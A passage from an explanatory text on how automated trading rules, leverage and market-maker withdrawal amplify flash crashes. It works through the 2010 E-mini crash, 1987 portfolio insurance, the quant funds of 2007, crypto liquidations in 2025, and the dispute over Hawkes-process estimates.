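| HFT programs | Trade very often and keep holdings small | Bought early, sold about 2,000 contracts into the fall, then traded rapidly with each other |
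| Slower market-making programs | Buy from sellers, sell to buyers and limit their holdings | Stayed within their usual limits, but largely stopped buying into the fall |
| Arbitrage programs | Buy the cheaper of two equivalent assets and sell the dearer one | Bought the E-mini and sold SPY and shares, which spread the fall |
| Stop-loss orders | Sell once the price falls to a chosen level | Sold at whatever bid was left, in some cases one cent |
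| Placeholder quotes | Meet the duty to quote without trading | Became the best prices available, and traded |
| Firms' automatic pauses | Stop trading when prices or data look abnormal | Took many firms out of the market when buyers were scarce |
| Sarao's layering program | Show large sell orders and avoid trading them | Added to the visible imbalance, with little measurable effect on the price |
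| The CME's Stop Logic | Halt trading before a chain of stop-loss orders moves the price too far | Halted the E-mini for five seconds, after which the price recovered |

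## How selling rules that are harmless alone reinforce one another

Most of the programs that traded on 6 May 2010 worked as designed. Sound programs can still cause a crash together if each sells when prices fall, because one program's sales lower the price that all the others respond to.

### The feedback gain

Suppose a market contains several automatic selling rules. Rule i sells kᵢ dollars' worth of shares for each 1% fall in the price, and each dollar sold lowers the price by λ percent. Bad news or a large sale by someone else now lowers the price by s percent.

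The rules together sell s × Σkᵢ dollars in response, which lowers the price by another λ × s × Σkᵢ percent. The feedback gain is the further fall that this automatic selling causes for each unit of initial fall:

G = λ × Σkᵢ

The first round of selling therefore adds Gs to the fall. The rules respond to that fall as well, so a second round adds G²s, a third adds G³s, and so on. If G is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total fall is

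s + Gs + G²s + G³s + … = s / (1 − G)

If G is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives the same formula in a study of AI-run portfolios with common risk rules. In its simulations, a gain of 0.5 doubled the initial move, and a gain of 0.95 multiplied it by 19.9, close to the theoretical 20.

Now let every rule be a copy of one algorithm with a gain of 0.01, and let the initial shock be 1%.

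| Copies | G | Total fall | Further fall if one more copy joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2% | 0.04 percentage points |
| 90 | 0.90 | 10% | 1.1 percentage points |
| 95 | 0.95 | 20% | 5 percentage points |
| 100 | 1.00 | No stable end | |

An owner who tests the algorithm alone will find that it turns a 1% fall into a 1.01% fall, a difference too small to notice in ordinary price movements. If 90 copies are already running, adding the same algorithm deepens the fall by more than a percentage point. The harm depends on how many others are selling, which the owner usually can't see.

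Different rules can also reinforce one another, because only the sum of the kᵢ enters the formula. A pension fund's hedging program and a day trader's stop-loss order count equally if they sell the same amount for the same fall.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that no new buyers arrive. An investor who buys as the price falls has a negative k and lowers the gain. With 90 copies of the algorithm and buyers whose combined gain is −0.4, G is 0.5, and the 1% shock ends at 2% instead of 10%. But an investor who needs an hour to decide can't stop a fall that takes four minutes. G can therefore be above 1 for a few minutes and well below it over the whole day, which would produce a steep fall followed by a recovery.

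It also assumes linear impact, meaning that the second million dollars sold lowers the price as much as the first. Research on large orders often finds that impact grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the quantity. In the market with 100 copies, the selling that follows a 1% fall lowers the price by another 1%. If impact there follows a square root, the total fall x satisfies x = 1 + √x, and the price stops falling after a drop of about 2.6%. In a fuller model, Kohli also found that cascades limited themselves, because the gain shrank as unabsorbed selling built up. The square root amplifies small shocks proportionally more, so a first fall of 0.01% would grow to about 1%, but most selling rules ignore moves that small.

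Impact can also rise during a crash. On 6 May 2010, few bids remained in the E-mini's order book by the time of the five-second pause, so each contract sold could move the price much further than usual. If λ doubles in a market with 50 copies, G rises from 0.5 to 1, and a 1% shock that would have stopped at a 2% fall instead keeps growing without settling.

Even with G above 1, prices stop falling before they reach zero, because funds run out of shares to sell, exchanges halt trading, or the price gets low enough to attract buyers who were not watching before. "No stable end" means only that nothing in the rules themselves stops the fall.

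### An order that follows trading volume

Waddell & Reed's algorithm in 2010 ignored prices, so it had no k of this kind. Its loop ran through trading volume, because the volume of which it sold 9% included its own sales and any trades they led to. Let s(t) now be the number of contracts it sells in minute t, V the volume that other traders would have produced anyway, and m the volume that each contract sold generates, including the sale itself. Then

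s(t+1) = 0.09 × (V + m × s(t))

If 0.09m is below 1, sales settle at 0.09V / (1 − 0.09m) a minute, which is the earlier formula with 0.09m as the gain.

Suppose V is 10,000 contracts a minute. With m = 1, the buyers keep what they buy, and the algorithm settles at about 990 contracts a minute, taking about 76 minutes to sell all 75,000. With m = 8, each contract changes hands seven more times as short-term traders pass it on. The algorithm then settles at about 3,200 a minute and finishes in roughly 23 minutes, although its instructions are the same and no investor wants to buy more than before. If m exceeded about 11, sales would keep accelerating until the order was complete.

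The real algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. If it kept to its 9% target, total volume averaged about 30,000 contracts a minute. That fits V = 10,000 with m around 7 and V = 27,000 with m = 1 equally well. Other traders were nervous that afternoon and had their own reasons to trade, so a high V is quite plausible. Trading records show total volume, but not how much of it would have occurred without the seller.

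The best evidence for a large m comes from the 14 seconds just before the pause, when HFTs mostly traded with each other. From the figures that Kirilenko and colleagues quote, total volume in those seconds was about 55,000 contracts, enough to make the algorithm sell about 5,000 more. But the algorithm based its sales on volume over the previous minute, so most of those extra sales would have come after the pause, when prices were rising. The loop almost certainly made the algorithm sell faster at some point, but the data don't show that it made the price fall further.

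### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a strategy that sold shares or index futures as the market fell, to limit a fund's losses. In a simplified version, a fund of $100 million aims to keep at least $80 million, so it has a cushion of $20 million. It holds three times its cushion, $60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and the cushion shrinks to $14 million. It can now hold only $42 million in shares, so it sells $12 million of the $54 million it has left. Its k is $1.2 million in sales for each 1% fall.

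Investors had $60–90 billion under such formulas in 1987, according to Kohli. People were already discussing the danger before the crash. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) quotes a Wall Street Journal article of 12 October that reported fears the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

The market began to fall two days later, after a bad trade figure and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday 16 October, the S&P 500 had lost more than 9% in a week, and the insurers had sold less than their models required. Other institutions guessed that the remaining sales were coming and sold first. On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%.

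The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) investigated the crash using records of individual transactions. On that Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of the volume that did not involve the exchange's own floor traders. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly. One institution sold 13 baskets of shares, each worth almost $100 million, by about 2 p.m. Yet the insurers sold only a small fraction of what they would have sold by following their models.

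The task force concluded that this price-insensitive selling played a prominent role in the crash, and that insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity". Their strategies needed far more buyers than the market could supply once everyone was selling. A fund like the one in the example could reasonably expect to sell $12 million of shares during a 10% fall, but the funds together could not expect to sell thousands of times that amount.

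The task force estimated that the formulas called for $20–30 billion of sales over a few days, in which the Dow fell by almost a third. Σkᵢ was therefore roughly $0.6–1 billion for each 1% fall. For the gain G to reach 0.5, each billion dollars sold would have had to lower the market by 0.5–0.8%. We can't tell from the trading records whether it did, because many others were selling at the same time for their own reasons.

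Tuesday's events come closer to a test. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m., which cut off most of the portfolio insurers, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., the insurers began selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This is what one would expect if their selling was driving prices down. But the suspension also removed the very low futures prices that had been deterring share buyers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the insurers' sales.

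Others gave portfolio insurance less of the blame. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* used the futures regulator's data on large traders and attributed only 12–24% of futures selling to it. Most of the gap between this estimate and higher ones comes from the choice of denominator. Portfolio insurers sold 34,500 of the 162,000 futures contracts traded on the Monday, or 21%, and their share doubles if floor traders are excluded. *Stock Market Crashes*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, argued that nobody can disentangle the causes, and that the stock market had failed while the newer futures and options markets worked correctly.

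The strongest evidence against the feedback account is that Tokyo and London fell by just under 15% overnight, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. The task force thought that other markets would naturally follow New York down. That is reasonable, but it also means that frightened people can produce a very large fall without following a formula. Portfolio insurance probably deepened the American crash considerably, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

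### Borrowed money and the funding spiral

Borrowing can impose a selling rule on investors who never chose one. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. Its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least 10% of the position, a share called the margin. If the shares fall by 1%, they are worth $99 million and the fund's own money is down to $9 million, which supports a position of only $90 million. The fund must then sell $9 million of shares, while a fund with the same shares and no debt would not have to sell any.

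A fund that must keep L dollars of shares for each dollar of its own money sells (L − 1)% of its position for each 1% fall in their price. The simplified portfolio insurer follows the same formula with L = 3. Borrowing therefore increases k, and hence G, even if the number of funds stays the same.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, showed how this can reinforce itself in two ways. In a loss spiral, falling prices use up traders' own money and force them to sell, which lowers prices further. In a margin spiral, lenders also raise their margins because prices have become more volatile. If the lender in the example raises the margin to 15% after the 1% fall, the fund's $9 million supports only $60 million of shares, and it must sell $39 million instead of $9 million. A lender has good reason to raise the margin if it can't tell whether prices fell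 because of bad news or a temporary lack of buyers. If it knew the cause was a temporary lack of buyers, it could safely lower the margin, which would dampen the fall.

Some of this happened in October 1987. Carlson describes record margin calls, which are demands that traders add money to cover their losses. The futures exchange collected from the losers before it paid the winners, so a trader with two positions that cancelled out still had to find cash for the losing one before receiving the gain on the other. On the Tuesday, two New York investment banks waited until late afternoon for about $1.5 billion. False rumours spread that the exchange's clearing house, which guarantees its trades, could not pay, and some investors stopped trading there.

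### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The feedback can also affect one set of shares while the rest of the market looks calm. Between 7 and 9 August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules suffered extraordinary losses. Most were "market neutral", meaning they bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts so that the effects of a general rise or fall would roughly cancel out. The S&P 500 rose on the first two of those days.

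Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' own records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better, with a weight for share i of

wᵢ = −(1/N) × (Rᵢ − R̄)

where N is the number of shares, Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and R̄ is the average return. The strategy lost 1.16% on the Tuesday, 2.83% on the Wednesday and 2.86% on the Thursday. On the Friday it gained 5.92%.

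Borrowing would have multiplied those modest losses. A fund with $4 of purchases and $4 of bets on falling prices for each dollar of its own would have lost about 25% in three days. If it had kept all its positions, Friday's recovery would have reduced its loss for the week to about 7%. If it had closed them on Thursday night to satisfy a lender or its own risk rules, it would have locked in the full 25% loss.

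Khandani and Lo proposed that one large fund had closed its positions quickly, perhaps after a margin call on unrelated investments. It would have sold shares that similar funds owned and bought back shares they had bet against, causing losses at all of them. Some then cut their own positions, which caused further losses at the others. The quick recovery supports this explanation, since a real change in the companies' prospects would not have reversed by Friday. The explanation is still an inference from prices, and nobody has publicly identified the first seller. The funds had developed their programs separately and mostly in secret, but they held similar positions because they had studied the same historical data.

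### Automatic liquidations on 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have fully automated the margin call. Many of their customers trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and have no expiry date. A trader with $1,000 can hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin. If the price falls by a little over 9%, most of the $1,000 is gone, and the exchange's program sells the position without the trader's approval.

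Under this rule, the trader sells nothing during the first 9% of the fall, then everything at once. The gain therefore depends on how many traders have their limits just below the current price. A market can go through dozens of small falls without any forced selling, and then a slightly larger fall can trigger billions of dollars of it.

On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. CoinGlass, a company that collects data from the exchanges, counted more than $19 billion of positions liquidated within 24 hours, held by about 1.6 million traders. The figure is the full size of the positions, most of it borrowed, so the traders' own losses were much smaller. It also includes some bets on falling prices, and closing those requires buying.

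When there were too few buyers for the forced sales, some exchanges used auto-deleveraging. They closed the positions of traders who had been profiting from the fall and matched them with the positions of customers who had run out of money. This keeps a forced sale out of the order book, which interrupts the loop. But some of the profitable traders had bet on a fall only to protect coins they owned. Once the exchange closed those bets, these traders had a new reason to sell their coins.

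The feedback almost certainly occurred in this episode, because the exchanges' rules required it and the liquidations are on record. Its strength is harder to determine, because the tariff threat was real news and prices would have fallen somewhat without any forced selling.

### Estimating how much trading earlier trading triggers

Physicists and statisticians have tried to measure this kind of feedback from price data alone. They borrowed a method from the study of earthquakes, in which each shock makes further shocks more likely for a while. A self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, treats price changes the same way. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, used this version:

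r(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here r(t) is the expected number of price changes per second at time t. The first term, μ, is the rate of changes that come from outside, such as reactions to news. The sum covers all earlier price changes, at times tᵢ. Each of them triggers n more on average, most of them within a time of about 1/β. Those trigger others in turn, so one outside change leads to an average of 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) price changes, including itself. If n is 0.75, the total is four, and three of those are triggered.

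The arithmetic is the same as for the feedback gain, but n and G measure different things. The model counts price changes, whatever their size, and treats rises and falls alike, so an n of 0.95 doesn't mean that a 1% fall would become a 20% fall.

Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to 24 million price changes in the E-mini between 1998 and August 2010, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. They estimated that n was around 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002, and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They attributed the rise to algorithmic and high-frequency trading. On 6 May 2010, n reached 0.95 at the height of the crash, but it had hardly changed on 27 April, when the market fell sharply after a downgrade of Greece's debt.

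They also suggested that n could warn of crashes, because it had risen above its 95th percentile by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, just before the large sale began. But by definition one reading in 20 is above the 95th percentile, so an exchange with a new estimate every five minutes could expect several such alarms on an average day.

#### The dispute over the rising trend

In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) reached a very different conclusion about the same market. They argued that the influence of a price change fades much more slowly than the exponential term allows. In their model it falls with time τ as 1/τ^1.15, so some triggered changes come hours or days later. When they fitted the model to two-month periods from 1998 to 2011, n was close to 1 throughout, so by their account the share of triggered price changes had not risen. Reactions had only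 become faster, as the shortest delay in the model shrank at roughly the pace of improvements in computers.

Faster reactions can look like more feedback. Under Hardiman and colleagues' formula, the share of triggered changes that arrive more than T seconds later is about (τ₀/T)^0.15, where τ₀ is the shortest delay. About 32% arrive after more than 30 minutes if τ₀ is one second, but only about 12% if it is a millisecond. A 30-minute window misses these late changes, so the measured n rises as τ₀ shortens, even though the true n stays the same. Hardiman and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which they set n to 1 in every year and shortened the delay as in the real market. When they applied the earlier method, the measured n rose steadily, much as in the published results.

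Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that the long periods had inflated the estimate. Trading is busier on some days than on others, and fitting a model with a constant outside rate wrongly attributes the extra trading on busy days to chains of triggered events. When they fitted the model to artificial data in which no event triggered any other and only the average rate changed from time to time, n was close to 1, although the true value was 0. A few unusually long gaps between events could also raise the estimate.

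Each side had shown that the other side's method could produce that side's main result even from data in which the result was false. Later work has not fully settled the dispute. The review article *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) notes that Hardiman and Bouchaud again found a stable n near 1, using a method that doesn't assume a particular shape for the memory. But *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats a fitted value of 1 as a sign of changing conditions, a badly chosen model or a numerical problem, rather than of a market truly on the edge of instability. The claim that automation raised n from 0.3 to above 0.7 is the weakest of the disputed claims, because an increase in speed alone would have produced the same estimates.

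#### What counts as a triggered price change

The data can also contain false events. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight heavily traded US shares in 2016 and 2017. These shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, and a central service combines the best bids and offers into one feed. When the price moves, one exchange's update often reaches the service a fraction of a millisecond before another's, so the feed records two price changes instead of one. The model counts the second as triggered by the first. About half of the recorded changes were duplicates of this kind, and the raw data showed about three times as much triggering within one second as the cleaned data. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this fault doesn't affect the dispute about its history.

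Price changes can also cluster without triggering one another. An execution algorithm that splits one large order into 300 small ones can cause a long series of price changes. The model would count many of them as effects of earlier ones, although they all result from one investor's decision. Separate evidence suggests that markets generate many of their own movements. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) cites earlier research in which most large intraday jumps in the prices of single shares occurred independently of news. But a jump without news may also come from one investor's large order, without any feedback.

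The most recent criticism applies to both sides. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) points out that most studies assume n is constant and below 1, so they cannot detect short periods when it is above 1. Sornette simulated a process in which n was 0.65 except for a brief episode at 1.35. Its average over time was 0.79, but the standard method typically gave an estimate of 0.96. An estimate near 1 may therefore come from a market that is usually stable but occasionally and briefly very unstable. That would fit the pattern of flash crashes better than a market that is always close to instability. Sornette tested a method for detecting such episodes on simulated data and on the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea, but has not yet applied it to a flash crash.

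## Why market makers stop supplying liquidity under stress

Automatic selling lowers prices most when few bids are waiting. In electronic markets, market makers post many of the bids and have little or no obligation to keep them there. A market maker who withdraws during a sudden fall is usually following a sensible rule, but prices can collapse if many do so within the same few minutes.

### Why a careful firm withdraws

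A market maker might bid $100.00 for a share, offer it at $100.01 and hold no more than 2,000 shares. While buyers and sellers arrive in similar numbers, it earns a cent on each share it buys and resells. If only sellers arrive, its holdings soon reach 2,000 shares. A ten-cent fall in the price then costs it $200, as much as it earns by buying and reselling 20,000 shares. It therefore lowers its bids as its holdings grow, and stops bidding at the limit. The same holdings are riskier when prices are volatile, and Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast market makers respond to volatility by lowering their limits on holdings.

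A market maker also loses money to sellers who know more. Suppose there is a probability q that the seller knows of bad news that will lower the share's value by D. To break even on average, the market maker must bid below its own estimate of the value by

s = qD

If the chance q that a seller is informed is 1%, and the loss D from buying from an informed seller is 50 cents, the market maker can cover the expected loss by bidding half a cent lower. But when the price drops for no visible reason, some sellers may well know why. If q rises to 20%, the bid has to be ten cents lower. The market maker doesn't know D either, so the only safe choice may be to bid far below the last price or not at all.

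Late or faulty data makes every bid riskier. According to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds late, or more, for over five minutes from 2:44 p.m. The E-mini had just fallen about 3% in four minutes. At that pace, a $100 share loses 25 cents in 20 seconds, so a market maker relying on the delayed quotes could have overpaid by 25 cents on a trade meant to earn one cent.

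Firms program their systems to stop trading when prices, losses or holdings pass a preset level. A person then decides when to restart. Stopping usually costs the firm a few minutes' profit, while trading through a data fault or a real crash could cost it far more.

### How separate pauses empty the order book

Suppose ten firms make the market in one stock. Each firm's bids can absorb 1,000 shares for every 1% fall in the price, and investors are selling 10,000 shares a minute. Two firms have set their programs to pause once the price has fallen 1%, two more at 2%, and so on up to 5%. Pauses take effect at the end of the minute, and no other buyers arrive.

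| Minute | Firms still bidding | Fall during the minute | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| 3 | 6 | 1.67% | 3.92% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.50% | 6.42% |
| 5 | 0 | No bids left | |

If all ten firms had stayed, the price would have fallen by 4% in four minutes, and there would still have been bids. But a firm that tested its own pause would find that pausing limits its losses and does almost no harm to the market, since losing one firm in ten only increases the next minute's fall from 1% to 1.11%.

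Staying in the market becomes more dangerous for a market maker as others leave. With ten firms active, each buys 1,000 shares a minute. A firm that stayed alone would have to buy all 10,000 while the price fell 10% a minute.

After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, regulators asked trading firms how they had decided whether to keep trading. According to the regulators' joint report, many automated systems paused when prices moved past preset thresholds, and people at each firm then had to judge whether to resume. They worried that the prices might come from bad data, that their losses or holdings would exceed the firm's limits, and that their systems might not cope with the volume. They also knew that the exchanges might cancel trades, which could leave them with positions they did not want. Because so many kinds of securities were falling together, some feared that a catastrophe had happened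 that they had not yet heard about.

Some firms then widened the gap between their bids and offers, others offered smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market completely. Some switched to manual trading but could keep up with only some of their usual securities. The firms were explaining their own conduct to regulators and had reason to stress their prudence, but their accounts fit the empty order books in hundreds of shares that afternoon. The regulators' preliminary report, as FOW quotes it, had also described many active participants withdrawing from the E-mini within 15 minutes.

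### What theory predicts, and the test of 2010

Sanford Grossman and Merton Miller published the standard theory in 1988. Sellers and buyers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers buy from the sellers and hold the asset until other buyers come. They demand a discount for the risk of holding it. In a simplified version of the model, the discount is

d = aσ²Q / M

where Q is the quantity for sale, M is the number of market makers, σ is the volatility of the price while they wait, and a measures how much they dislike risk. Suppose 100 market makers absorb 10,000 shares at a discount of five cents. If half of them leave, the discount doubles to ten cents. If volatility also doubles, it rises to 40 cents.

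Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang asked why too few market makers are ready to trade when markets come under stress. Being in the market all the time is expensive because it takes staff, equipment and capital. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarise the theory, market makers therefore choose a capacity too small to absorb a large temporary wave of selling. When such a wave comes, the price must fall far enough to persuade reluctant firms to hold more of the asset. This can happen without bad news, and even if buyers' and sellers' needs would cancel out over time.

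The E-mini records from 2010 fit the theory's main prediction. The combined holdings of the HFTs peaked at about 4,000 contracts and those of the slower market makers at about 1,500, far below the 75,000 in Waddell & Reed's order. Even the net selling by long-term investors during the fall was roughly six times the two peaks together.

Neither group held more on 6 May than on the three days before, although prices were far lower. In the formula, a larger discount makes each market maker buy more, and higher volatility makes each buy less. The two effects may have cancelled out, or the firms may have had fixed limits, in which case they would not have bought more however far prices fell. Trading records can't show which explanation is correct.

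Just before the five-second pause, the HFTs sold much of what they had already bought. The slower market makers had bought contracts early in the price fall and kept them until after the pause.

### Extreme price moves on Nasdaq

Showing how market makers usually behave in sharp price moves takes data from more than a single afternoon. *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017) includes a study that Sokolov wrote with Jonathan Brogaard and four others, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2018. The study uses trading records from 2008 and 2009 for 40 large US companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Nasdaq had identified 26 independent firms as high-frequency traders, and the records show whether these firms had posted the waiting order in each trade or traded against it.

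The researchers split the two years into ten-second intervals for each company. They adjusted for movements of the whole market and classed the largest 0.1% of price changes as extreme. This gave 45,200 extreme moves, about half of them upwards. The average extreme move was 0.48%, 17 times the size of an ordinary ten-second change.

In an average extreme price move, high-frequency traders bought or sold a net 2,296 shares in the direction of the move by filling waiting orders. They traded a net 2,539 shares against the move through orders they had posted, so overall they traded 243 shares against it.

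This small average combines two opposite patterns. When only one company's shares made an extreme move, HFTs absorbed a net 1,296 shares. When two or more companies' shares did so in the same ten seconds, as in 57% of the sample, HFTs traded an average of 549 shares per company in the direction of the move. HFTs switched from absorbing shares to trading with the move when about three companies were involved. If 70% of the extreme moves had involved several companies, the overall average would have been close to zero.

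High-frequency traders (HFTs) absorbed more shares during larger price moves: 546 in the largest quarter of the moves, compared with 116 in the smallest. But after four extreme moves in the same direction on one day, they no longer absorbed a significant amount.

Limits on total risk probably explain why the number of companies matters so much. Suppose a firm has equal holdings in 100 companies. If their prices move independently, gains on some offset losses on others, and the firm's total risk is ten times that of one holding. If the prices start moving together, total risk rises to 100 times that of one holding, and a firm that was already at its firm-wide risk limit would have to cut every holding by 90%.

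Brogaard and colleagues estimated how much the HFTs could lose in the next ten seconds if prices moved against their recent purchases and sales by an amount seen only 1% of the time. The estimate was $287 in ordinary intervals, $936 when one company had an extreme move and over $5,000 when more than ten did. These sums are small for trading firms, and the data did not include individual firms' positions or limits. The estimates therefore show how quickly risk grows, but not why any firm stopped supplying liquidity.

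Less extreme price moves rarely cause a general withdrawal of market makers. In a separate essay, Sokolov found that more orders were waiting to absorb the largest tenth of intraday price movements on Canadian and US markets than to absorb the rest.

### Paid market makers in Paris

Some exchanges pay firms to keep bids and offers in the book. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) concluded that HFTs cause or magnify flash crashes even when an exchange pays them to supply liquidity. The journal version, *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. It found that whether designated market makers supply liquidity when prices fall sharply depends on how many companies' shares are falling.

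Both versions examine the same 148 falls in the share prices of 37 large French companies, traded in Paris in 2013. A statistical test picked out periods when a price fell steadily and unusually fast for its current volatility. The average fall was 1.35% in 9.5 minutes. The French regulator had identified the HFTs, and the exchange's records showed which orders came from firms acting under a market-making contract. All of these firms were HFTs, some of them specialised trading companies and others investment banks.

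In the 121 falls that affected one company or only a few, the banks' market makers bought at every stage. The specialised market makers also bought, though less consistently. The other 27 falls took place on two days. Fourteen companies' shares fell on 17 April, after the French government had announced budget cuts, and thirteen fell on 3 September without any known news. On these days the specialised market makers sold during the middle third of the fall and the banks' market makers sold during the last third, while slower traders bought throughout.

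The contracts allowed the firms to do this. They had to keep a bid and an offer in the book for 95% of the trading day, but these could be far from the best price. They could stop quoting for the remaining 5%, about 25 minutes, which is longer than an average fall lasted. A separate rule required them to match the best price only part of the time, initially 10%.

The payment also fell far short of covering the risk. In an average fall, the banks' market makers earned about €25 in rebates for supplying liquidity. They lost about €2,800 in each of the 121 more isolated falls. In the widespread falls, when they sold, they lost an average of €76, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their losses in the isolated falls equalled about 6% of the roughly €5.5 million they made over the whole year before fees. They could have afforded to keep buying in the widespread falls too, but they had little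 reason to under the contract.

The evidence that paid market makers sell in widespread falls is closer to two observations than 27, because falls on the same day are not independent. Bellia and colleagues also found many moments of extreme selling that did not lead to a steep fall. Paid market makers often sold then as well, but slower traders bought much more. These slower buyers seem to have mattered more than what the paid market makers did.

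### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Grouping the results by the number of companies affected resolves much of the apparent conflict between the 2020 version from Paris and the Nasdaq study. The Paris version attributes crashes to HFTs, while the Nasdaq study finds that HFTs resist extreme moves on average.

| | Brogaard and colleagues | Bellia and colleagues, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 40 US companies, 2008–2009 | 37 French companies, 2013 |
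| Events | 45,200 rises and falls | 148 falls |
| Typical event | 0.48% in ten seconds | 1.35% in 9.5 minutes |
| Traders of interest | 26 independent HFT firms | Paid market makers, including banks |
| One company affected | HFTs resisted the move | Market makers bought (this group includes falls in up to four companies) |
| Many companies affected | HFTs traded with the move | Market makers sold |

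The two definitions identify different events. On 25 June 2013, shares in the French engineering company Technip fell by 2.35% in about 15 minutes. They fell in many small steps, none extreme by the ten-second rule. The largest ten-second drop that day came over an hour earlier, when the price hardly changed overall. When Bellia and colleagues applied the two main ten-second rules from the Nasdaq study to their own data, one rule detected only 39 of the 148 falls and the other only 28.

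The label "HFT" also covers different traders in different studies. Nasdaq's list contained only independent firms. The 2020 version of the Paris study also counted investment banks and their clients, and the banks' trading for their own accounts typically started the selling. The 2025 version no longer calls the clients HFTs, because the regulator's label did not show that they were trading for themselves.

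The French falls also mostly did not reverse. In the isolated falls, prices dropped about 1.4% from shortly before the start to the lowest point, then recovered 0.3 percentage points. In the widespread falls, they dropped 2.1% and recovered 0.8 points. The average event was therefore not a flash crash in the usual sense, and the 2025 version calls these events "extreme price movements". A trader who sells while a price is moving to a lasting lower level helps it get there sooner. The harm lies in the part of the fall that later reversed, which was larger in the widespread falls.

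Differences in definition may not fully explain the conflicting results. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied price moves lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010, and found that HFTs made them significantly worse. A firm that sells in the first second of a fall and buys during the next nine would look harmful in their data but helpful over ten seconds. However, Brogaard and colleagues also examined their extreme moves second by second, and found no point at which HFTs as a group traded in the direction of the move. The two samples contain different shares and events, so both results could be correct.

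The 2010 crash fits the pattern for widespread moves. The E-mini is a single contract, but its price depends on 500 companies, so a market maker who buys it takes on the risk of the whole market. Brogaard and colleagues cite an earlier version of Kirilenko and colleagues' research as evidence that HFTs withdrew in 2010, but the published article found no significant change in how HFTs traded as the price fell. This does not mean that they supported the price, because they normally sold when it dropped.

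The slower market makers of 2010 were more like the paid market makers in Paris, because their behaviour also changed. On ordinary days they tended to buy in the same second as the price fell. During the crash they almost stopped doing this, although they still added to their holdings as prices declined. Bellia and colleagues applied a version of the 2010 test to their 148 price falls and found that the paid market makers changed their behaviour in the widespread falls but not in the isolated ones.

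### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

A sudden price move doesn't require an order as large as Waddell & Reed's. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury note fell by about 0.16 percentage points and recovered within about 12 minutes. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so this was a flash rally, and the market needed sellers. The US agencies that investigated it found no single cause. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, their joint report, describes how firms supplied less liquidity as the market became more volatile. Banks that dealt in Treasuries widened the gap between their bids and offers, while principal trading firms kept quoting but offered smaller quantities. Both responses limited the firms' own risk, but an ordinary order could then move the price further.

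On 7 October 2016, sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon recovered much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements concluded that several factors had combined, including the time of day, when few sterling dealers were working. Its report described the episode as another in "a series of flash events" (quoted by Bellia and colleagues) that had spread to markets whose size once gave some protection. The evidence against a single large seller as the cause is weaker for sterling than for Treasuries, because currency trading has no central exchange with records of every order.

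## How a crash spreads between linked markets

On 6 May 2010, the fall in prices spread from E-mini futures to the S&P 500 fund SPY and then to hundreds of individual shares, partly through arbitrage. Arbitrage then seems to have broken down, which left Waddell & Reed, a large seller of futures, dependent on buyers in the futures market alone. Market makers can also spread a shortage of buyers without arbitrage, because they use prices in one market to decide what to bid in another.

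### One arbitrage trade

Suppose the S&P 500 is at 1,100. A share of SPY costs about a tenth of the index, so one E-mini contract, at $50 a point, is equivalent to 500 SPY shares. A large seller pushes the E-mini down to 1,097 while buyers still bid $110.00 for SPY. An arbitrageur buys one contract, worth $54,850, and sells 500 SPY shares for $55,000, making $150 before costs.

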